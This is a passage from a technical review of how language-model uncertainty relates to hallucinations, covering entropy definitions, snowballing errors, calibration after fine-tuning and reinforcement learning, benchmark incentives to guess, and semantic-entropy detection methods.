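The APIs returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and some answers needed more than one token, so the measured entropies are probably a little too low. This can't explain the coin result, because two tokens cover every outcome. The models didn't lack the relevant knowledge either, since both could state the correct odds in words. The results fit Wagner and Abend's account of the biased coin.

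### A disputed distinction

Some researchers think the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself the problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that common definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. In the earlier example, where two plausible models are certain of opposite answers, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible, because only two remain.

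Wimmer, Sale and colleagues question the entropy formula for related reasons in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). According to the summary in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), one objection is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose every probability of answer A from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The total entropy is again 0.69, but the average entropy is 0.50, so the mutual information is only 0.19. The two opposed models give a mutual information of 0.69, although they allow only two values for that probability.

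Aleatoric uncertainty is also hard to define. If a program fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data it gets. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't reduce it, while others call it epistemic because a better model could. If a user asks an assistant for John Smith's date of birth without saying which John Smith, the spread of answers also looks irreducible, but the assistant can reduce it by asking which one the user means.

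Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. TokUR's results on maths problems fit this pattern, since both estimates detected errors about equally well.

The usual reply is that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" make sense only within a fixed setting, so the boundary between them can move without being arbitrary. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists what has to be fixed: the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the models under consideration and the distribution of the data. If two classes overlap when a program uses only one feature, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric. A second feature might separate them, but adding it changes the setting. Similarly, uncertainty about the John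 Smith question is aleatoric if the assistant must answer immediately and partly epistemic if it can ask for clarification.

This reply makes the definitions consistent, but it doesn't make the quantities easier to measure. Liang and colleagues note that the standard formula needs a distribution over parameters, which can't be approximated well for language models because they have too many parameters, and these are often inaccessible. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops the distinction because it is often unclear and doesn't matter for many practical uses.

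Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, replace it with four sources of uncertainty: the input, the parameters, the token distributions and the decoding process, which turns those distributions into text. This list is more useful to an engineer, who can rephrase a prompt or change the sampling settings. But Ou and colleagues note that uncertainty in the input and the parameters carries over into the token distributions, so token entropy still mixes several sources. Of the 21 methods they tested on trivia, maths and programming, those that compare several answers did best overall.

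Checking whether the model's alternatives exclude one another can help find false claims, but the test fails when the model is guessing among compatible alternatives. Claim-conditioned probability already relies on this test. An engraver has only one birth year, so if the model spreads its probability over ten years, its answer is probably wrong. If it spreads its probability over ten films in an actress's biography, the test gives the same result whether she appeared in all of them or in none, because the titles don't contradict each other.

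## Why does confidence return after the first false claim?

A model usually gives an answer even when it hasn't learned the fact. Its uncertainty shows at the token where it picks one of several possible answers. That answer is then part of the text, so claims that follow from it are easy to predict, whether or not it was right. In a series of connected false claims, the first may be the only one with a low probability.

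### How a guess becomes a premise

Suppose a model is writing about an obscure chemist who studied in Uppsala, and take these invented probabilities:

1. After "She studied at", the model gives 0.30 to the Sorbonne, 0.25 each to Uppsala and Göttingen, and 0.20 to Leiden.
2. The program draws "the Sorbonne", with a surprisal of 1.74 bits, and adds it to the text.
3. After "the Sorbonne in", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, or 0.03 bits.
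4. When it comes to her supervisor, the model names a chemist who taught at the Sorbonne, with a probability of 0.70, or 0.51 bits.

The city and the supervisor are both wrong, but they fit the university. The 0.98 is the probability that someone who studied at the Sorbonne studied in Paris. A reader wants to know the probability that this chemist did. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, connect the two with the law of total probability:

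P(city right) = P(city right | university right) × P(university right) + P(city right | university wrong) × P(university wrong)

Suppose an answer names the Sorbonne as someone's university, with a 0.30 chance of being right, and then names the city where that person studied. If the city is right 98% of the time when the university is right, and 2% of the time when it is wrong, its overall chance of being right is 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70, or about 0.31. A token score for the city uses the 0.98, which assumes that the university is right.

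Real answers show the same pattern. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured token entropy in Llama-3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions and found that it was highest at the first token of the answer, then dropped sharply. The first token's entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while the entropy of the second and third tokens did much worse. But the choice doesn't always happen at the first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined wrong answers to questions where the model had given the right answer substantial probability. In about 80% of them, the first token still fitted the right answer and the text went wrong later.

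### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the effect its usual name, "hallucination snowballing". They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

- whether a number is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a series of flights connects two cities (it never did)

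"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that they could not be expected to solve in a single step. Yet 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of GPT-4's began with "Yes" or "No", before any working. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. When the models gave a wrong answer, they always went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685.

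Zhang and colleagues then asked the same models about the false justifications in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, which means that many of these errors did not come from missing knowledge. The figures may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize their errors, because every claim in this check was false and a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

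Asking the models to think step by step stopped them from giving an early verdict. It eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But in 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it had made a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how confident the models were in the false justifications. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence in *Pigeonholing*. They inserted wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had given them, asked the same four-option science question again, and sampled 50 new answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of these answers fell from 1.16 bits to 1.00 after two wrong turns, 0.68 after five and 0.48 after ten. Entropy fell in 27 of 28 comparisons across seven models, including comparisons from a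 version in which the user suggested the wrong answer. It also fell when the inserted answers were correct, so low entropy after such a text is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

### Do errors cause more errors?

In SALT, corrupting the earlier items of an answer made later ones less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where models kept a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones, then checked whether the model added the right number to the latest total, so that a mistake carried over did not count twice. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier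 total was wrong.

Evidence from biographies is weaker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, checked the claims in biographies by GPT-4o against Wikipedia and Google results. Within a biography, the correlation between errors in consecutive claims was only about 0.1, and near zero for claims further apart. They also falsified first sentences, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date, and had the model continue. The sources supported 91.2% of the claims after a falsified first sentence and 90.8% after an original one.

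This was a mild test, because 83% of the claims in the altered sentences were still supported, compared with 97% in the originals. Little else in a biography also depends on a birth date, and a wrong university would probably affect more of the other claims.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the errors in longer texts to the model running out of facts it has learned well. In biographies of about 400 words on a single topic, such as early life or career, 86.0% of claims were supported. When the model split the same length between the two topics, 88.3% were supported. Later claims can therefore be less reliable than earlier ones even if no error has led to another.

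### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a stronger claim, that a model's own uncertainty is blind to much of what goes wrong after the first false claim. The argument compares the model, M, with a stronger reference model, R. For every possible next token x, it takes the log-ratio of their probabilities:

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_R(x)

This is positive if the model considers the token more likely than the reference does. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, weighted by its own probabilities, δ is the KL divergence between the two models. Its mean square splits exactly into two parts:

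mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The following invented cases have two possible tokens, A and B, and use natural logarithms:

| Model, A/B | Reference, A/B | Model's entropy | Squared mean gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 99/1 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 99/1 | 5/95 | 0.06 | 8.47 | 0.56 |

The model's entropy is the same in the top two rows, but the variance differs because it depends on the reference. Chakrabarti calls this variance "decoding risk" and concludes that no method can measure it from the model's probabilities alone.

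To see what happens in practice, Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual answers, with Qwen3-14B as the reference. Claude, using web search, labelled the claims. Entropy and both measures of disagreement jumped at the first unsupported claim. These are the values for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | Just before | At the first unsupported claim | Level it settles at | Tokens to halve |
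|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Mean gap | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation of δ | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

Entropy and the disagreement both jump, and part of each jump later disappears. Half of that part was gone within one token for entropy in all four models, while the disagreement took roughly 3 to 5 tokens. With DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer, as the reference, the disagreement took about 1 to 3 tokens.

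Entropy settled 11% to 45% above its earlier level, while the standard deviation of δ settled at most 9% higher. So entropy drops faster, but some of the extra uncertainty remains.

Three to five tokens is also short, often less than one claim. This is probably because the reference is given the same text as the model. After "She studied at the Sorbonne in", a stronger model will also predict "Paris", so the two models' predictions match even though the claim is false. Like the larger model that Ahdritz and colleagues used, the reference isn't a source of truth.

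### One unsupported claim after another

Chakrabarti next measured how often one unsupported claim follows another, using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. For the smallest model, 80% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 74% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.08. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71.

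The ratio rises with model size partly because larger models start from a lower rate. At a starting rate of 74%, the ratio could not exceed 1.35. For the three larger models, the difference was 20 or 21 percentage points.

As in SALT, differences in difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported in half the answers and 60% in the other half, and errors within each answer are independent. An unsupported claim is then more likely to come from a difficult answer, so the next claim is unsupported 50% of the time, compared with 33% after a supported claim, a ratio of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues calculated their correlation of 0.1 within each biography, which avoids this problem.

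To test causation, Chakrabarti changed the model's probabilities during writing to reduce the variance of δ without changing its mean. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. In four of them, trying to increase the variance did not help, which suggests that disturbing the text does not alone explain the improvement. But the method uses the stronger model during writing, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model afterwards. The test therefore shows that a reference can prevent errors, but it doesn't establish whether the model's own probabilities can reveal them.

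In another test, Chakrabarti reduced the variance only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But every second claim in the comparison group was unsupported by design, so any change that led to a different claim could only help. In the 8-billion-parameter model's mixed answers, half the claims that followed an unsupported one were supported, so sampling the second claim again might have done about as well.

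### Is the model's own uncertainty blind?

The formula proves that entropy doesn't determine the variance, but the two may still be correlated. In Chakrabarti's own data, both jump at the first unsupported claim. A detector only needs to give higher scores to false claims than to true ones, so it doesn't have to calculate the disagreement exactly.

Disagreement with the reference didn't detect unsupported claims especially well either. A model using only δ separated tokens in unsupported claims from tokens in supported ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. Obeso and colleagues got 0.71 to 0.76 on similar prompts using token scores that need no reference. The comparison is rough because they scored names, dates and similar details written by other models.

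Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its average was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on those that began a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, so a detector that missed the later claims would miss most of the errors.

But Chakrabarti scored only unsupported claims, so the results can't show whether semantic entropy became worse at separating false claims from true ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17 on unsupported claims. If it also fell on supported claims in the same positions, say from 0.15 to 0.06, the gap between the two would be unchanged. AUROC within those positions might then not fall, although a single threshold for the whole answer would miss more of the later errors.

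The earlier error can't directly explain the drop, either. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the original prompt, none of which continued from the false claim. A more likely explanation is that later claims are more obscure. The method sorts the 25 answers by whether they imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. If none of them mentions the chemist's supervisor, all 25 fall into the last group, so the entropy is zero.

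### Do false passages have low entropy?

Some studies find higher entropy in false passages. *Lost in Stories* (2026) examined long stories by two Qwen3 models and found that token entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with consistency errors than in the stories as a whole. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found higher average entropy in invalid stretches of reasoning than in valid ones.

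These results don't contradict the mechanism, which applies to false claims that fit the earlier text, not to passages that clash with it. An average over invalid reasoning also combines the first mistake with valid deductions from it. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, found that answers with false content had both more frequent jumps in entropy and longer stretches of low entropy.

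### Carrying the doubt forward

One remedy is to write doubt into the text. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models state their confidence after each step of a maths problem. Replacing the stated confidence at the first wrong step with 10% led to a correct answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than replacing it with 95%. Inserting the same doubt after a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points, so the error has to be found by some other means first. Before any replacement, the models' average stated confidence at their first mistake was 95% or more.

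A model can recognise an error and still be misled by it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Even when GPT-OSS-20B explicitly judged the draft incorrect, it did much worse than when it started without one. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without the draft.

Vazhentsev and colleagues instead correct the score and leave the text unchanged. Their program applies the formula above to each token, using the probability that the previous token is right, so uncertainty about one token carries over to the next. The model's probabilities don't give the chance that a token is right when the previous one is wrong, so a small regression model, trained on answers with known references, estimates it from attention weights.

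They report better results than earlier methods across nine datasets and three models. However, the tests ranked whole answers, so they don't show whether the method can find the false claims within an answer. The method also depends on the model being uncertain about its first guess. If the model had given the Sorbonne a probability of 0.95, there would have been little uncertainty to pass on.

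## Why are some false claims confident from the start?

A false claim can have a high probability even if nothing earlier in the answer led to it. The simplest cause is a mistake that appears repeatedly in the training text.

### Myths and birthdays

Suppose 80% of the sentences in the training text about human brain use repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brain, and the other 20% correctly say people use all of it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.8 has an average surprisal of 0.72 bits on these sentences, compared with 1.92 bits for a model that gives the truth 0.8, so pretraining favours the first model. That model is also perfectly calibrated to the text, because 80% of the sentences continue with the myth. Its surprisal is only 0.32 bits when it writes the myth but would be 2.32 bits if it wrote the truth, so a token score would flag the true claim instead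 of the false one.

By contrast, a birthday missing from the training text produces high uncertainty, as the engraver's birth year did. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, any date it writes has a surprisal of 8.5 bits. Token scores therefore make ignorance of an arbitrary fact much easier to detect than a popular error.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large collections of training text often contain factual errors, which base models can repeat. Later training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Mistakes that few people have noticed are probably harder to remove.

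### Why base models make errors at all

The main argument of Kalai and colleagues concerns training text without any errors. They prove that a calibrated base model will still make false statements, by comparing writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from false ones:

1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. The training text contains only valid ones.
2. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.
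3. Use the language model as a classifier. It accepts a text if it gives the text a probability above 1 / (number of possible errors).

The model's rate of false statements then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, by the same reasoning that Nakkiran and colleagues apply to short answers.

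The proof relies on the texts that the classifier rejects. Suppose valid texts that the model considers improbable make up 30% of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then put about 30% of its probability on improbable texts. Errors far outnumber valid texts among these, so most of the 30% goes to errors.

For an unseen birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. The formula, ignoring the option of saying "I don't know", gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the actual rate of 364/365.

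Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such gaps occur from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The singletons themselves need not be the facts a model gets wrong, because it could memorise a fact it has seen once. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower this limit slightly, to 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

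The theorem doesn't predict that these errors will be confident. In the birthday example, every false date has a surprisal of 8.5 bits. DeepSeek-V3, a model with later training, also varied its answers. Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A score based on the model's uncertainty might well have caught the error.

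The argument also does not fully explain false claims in general. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by the training documents. Under its definitions, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it makes a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version allows any division into valid texts and errors, but it still assumes that the training text is free of errors, so it leaves out the myths. Kalai and colleagues do expect errors in the training text to raise the error rate further.

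The singleton rate doesn't explain invented references either. In the later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models often make up publications, even though other texts usually mention a publication several times. They suggest that neural networks are less reliable than a database at storing titles.

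The lower limit applies only to calibrated models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make a false statement, but it would be a poor predictor of text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

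The 2026 paper shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions as written, then again with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
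| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, but only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so its earlier refusals had mostly been sensible.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how a test will score errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

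These results concern whether a model answers, not how probable its tokens are. A model can guess a date and still give that date a low probability. The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much this has influenced training. GPT-5-mini's many refusals suggest that developers can resist the incentive.

### How later training raises probabilities

Reinforcement learning can give guessed tokens a high probability if it rewards guessing. The model writes answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that the score usually applies to a whole answer or turn, while training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. If a biography gets a high score despite one false date, that date can become more probable along with the rest.

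Rewarding accuracy also favours certainty, because a model is right most often when it always gives the likeliest answer. Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and these match their chances of being right. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer 34% of the time (0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30²). Always choosing the first answer raises this to 40%, even though that answer is wrong 60% of the time.

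Developers usually limit such changes by penalising the model for moving too far from the base model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two, the best compromise is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(expected reward / β)

With a β of 0.05 and one point for a right answer, the first answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.83. A smaller β would bring it closer to 1.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early example of the effect. It plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning (Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots). The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later training made its calibration worse.

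More recent work has focused on models trained to reason by solving maths or coding problems, with a program checking their final answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that token entropy falls sharply during this training, which makes the model's answers less varied. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that calibration tended to be worse when entropy fell further. It traces the fall mainly to tokens in answers that scored better than the model's other attempts.

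*UloRL* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy more narrowly to continued training on tokens in correct answers that already have a high probability under the model. In all three models tested, entropy fell steadily under ordinary training but rose when the researchers left these tokens out. Developers can therefore avoid at least some of the loss by changing how they carry out the training.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers, may harm calibration less than reinforcement learning does. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration after supervised fine-tuning, because it minimises the same average surprisal as pretraining. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which the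 usual combination of the two damaged calibration. One explanation it discusses is "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences makes a model neglect alternative answers that may be correct.

The chat format may also make models more confident in their false claims. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

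### Lost calibration and lost ranking

Inflated probabilities don't necessarily make a token score worse at finding errors. Take four equally large groups of claims, with invented numbers:

| Share that is right | Base model's confidence | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

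Training A ruins the calibration but keeps the order, so the AUROC stays at 0.76. A developer could use some checked examples to work out that 0.88 should be read as 0.30, then rescale the other values in the same way. After training B, the AUROC is 0.50. No rescaling can help, because claims of very different reliability now get the same number.

The studies of falling entropy show that calibration gets worse, but not that ranking does too. Calibration and ranking can even move in opposite directions, as with the reasoning models in SALT that had the best calibration but the largest drop in AUROC.

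Supervised fine-tuning can improve how well average token probability ranks a model's outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this ranking before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. The PRR rose from 0.09 to 0.37 on English–Afrikaans translation and from 0.06 to 0.35 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. On school maths problems it stayed close to zero, no better than random. Each fine-tuning run covered only one task, so the gains may not carry over to the broader training of a chat assistant.

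### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Some confident errors come from neither missing knowledge nor a popular myth. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly, with high certainty, under another. They used trivia and search questions and tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models:

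1. They kept a question only if the model gave the right answer six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by sampling.
2. They asked it again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students named Alice and Bob take a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.
3. They collected the wrong answers and measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy.
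4. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. For the base Mistral model with the child's introduction, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5. Most of the models made more than 1,000 errors of this general kind, certain or not, on at most 20,000 questions.

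High-certainty errors tended to occur on the same questions under both introductions. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by token probability, the two sets of errors overlapped by 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for randomly chosen errors. The high-certainty errors are therefore not just noise.

In the Alice and Bob version, though, a wrong answer may simply be a good prediction of what Bob would write. The introduction describes Alice as the smarter student, mentions that most students get at least one of the four questions wrong, and has Bob answer. The same explanation can't account for the errors with the child's introduction, which gives no reason to expect a wrong answer.

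Some errors were above the threshold, which is unsurprising because no threshold perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Right answers still had higher certainty overall, so the scores were still somewhat useful.

Instruction tuning made the errors look more certain. About 20% of the wrong answers from Mistral's instruction-tuned version had a probability above 0.9, while about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a probability above 0.5. Simhi and colleagues conclude that certainty may be less useful for detecting errors in instruction-tuned models. But if the probabilities of right answers also rose, a higher threshold would offset part of the change, as with training A above.

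Rewording can also affect confidence in other ways. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases, so combining several helped it little.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), supports the distinction between ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. Adjusting the models' internal states to encourage correct answers removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it consistently got wrong.

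Both studies used short answers. Each claim in a long answer follows different text, which could cause errors in the same way as a changed introduction, but neither study tested this.

Sampling several answers and measuring how much they varied did not solve the problem. When Simhi and colleagues compared three ways of filtering out errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, this method missed more errors than token probability did.

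## Does comparing the meaning of several answers work better?

If a model has learned a fact, it usually gives the same answer each time, though the wording may change. If it is guessing, the answer itself is likely to change. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between answers.

### From wordings to meanings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

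1. Sample several answers from the model, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to an entailment model.
3. Work out each group's share of the total probability and compute the entropy of these shares.

The implication has to hold in both directions because a precise answer implies a vaguer one. "She was born in Warsaw" implies "She was born in Poland", but the second doesn't imply the first. The program adds the question to each answer before comparing them, since "Paris" alone doesn't state anything.

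If the token probabilities are available, the formulas are:

P(group) = total probability of the answers in the group / total probability of all sampled answers

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) ln P(group)

A discrete version needs only the text of the answers and uses counts instead:

P(group) = number of answers in the group / number of answers sampled

Suppose a model gives ten answers, all worded differently. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten mean the same thing, the discrete semantic entropy is 0. If they split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03.

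The two versions can differ when there are few samples. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33. The discrete version uses only the fact that two of the three answers agree, and gives 0.64.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question formed 3.89 groups on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got the question right. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

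### Results on short answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a revised version of the method on a larger scale. They used six chat and instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, real Google queries and school maths problems. The models answered in one sentence and saw no supporting passages.

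For each question, the program sampled ten answers in the ordinary way and an eleventh with very little randomness. GPT-3.5 grouped the ten answers, and GPT-4 compared the eleventh with the reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model's probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
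| Entropy of the sampled answers without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Entropy without grouping also uses several sampled answers, so the gain of 0.10 comes from comparing meanings rather than from sampling more text. Semantic entropy's averages stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. The classifier got worse when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

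Comparisons by Villani and colleagues and by Tomov and colleagues showed that semantic entropy doesn't always have this advantage. It works poorly when a question has several right answers, a limit that *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) sums up in its title.

### Why it fails on whole biographies

Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing. Each may include a fact that the other leaves out, such as a marriage, so neither implies the other. Ten sampled biographies therefore form ten groups, and the discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for every person, however much the model has learned about them. The version that uses token probabilities still varies, but with one answer per group it reduces to the entropy of the strings.

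The problem also affects answers much shorter than a biography. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a SQuAD question and the number of groups those answers formed. The model's answers averaged only about four words across the study's five datasets.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, used semantic entropy to score whole answers to LongFact prompts. For Llama3-70B, the score's correlation with the share of supported claims was −0.067. A useful score would have a strong negative correlation, because more uncertain answers should have a smaller share of supported claims. Luo and colleagues point out that sampled answers also differ in topic. Of two answers about Einstein, one may focus on his academic work and the other on his personal life.

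Resampling each sentence while keeping the earlier text fixed doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often covered different aspects of the person's life, such as family in one sample and profession in another.

### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ask the model about each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
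2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the specific facts in it.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the biography up to that point.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

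The biography of the invented chemist, who studied in Uppsala, might contain the claim "She studied at the Sorbonne". When asked where she studied, the model might answer "the Sorbonne", "Uppsala" and "Göttingen". Together with the claim, these answers form groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04. When asked which country she studied in, the model might answer "France" twice and "Sweden" once. With the claim included, the groups have three members and one, for an entropy of 0.56. The average over the two questions is 0.80, out of a possible 1.39.

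The second question shows why the researchers loosened the grouping rule for biographies. "She studied at the Sorbonne" implies that she studied in France, but not the reverse. The strict rule would therefore put the claim and the answer "France" in different groups even though they agree. The looser rule groups two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.

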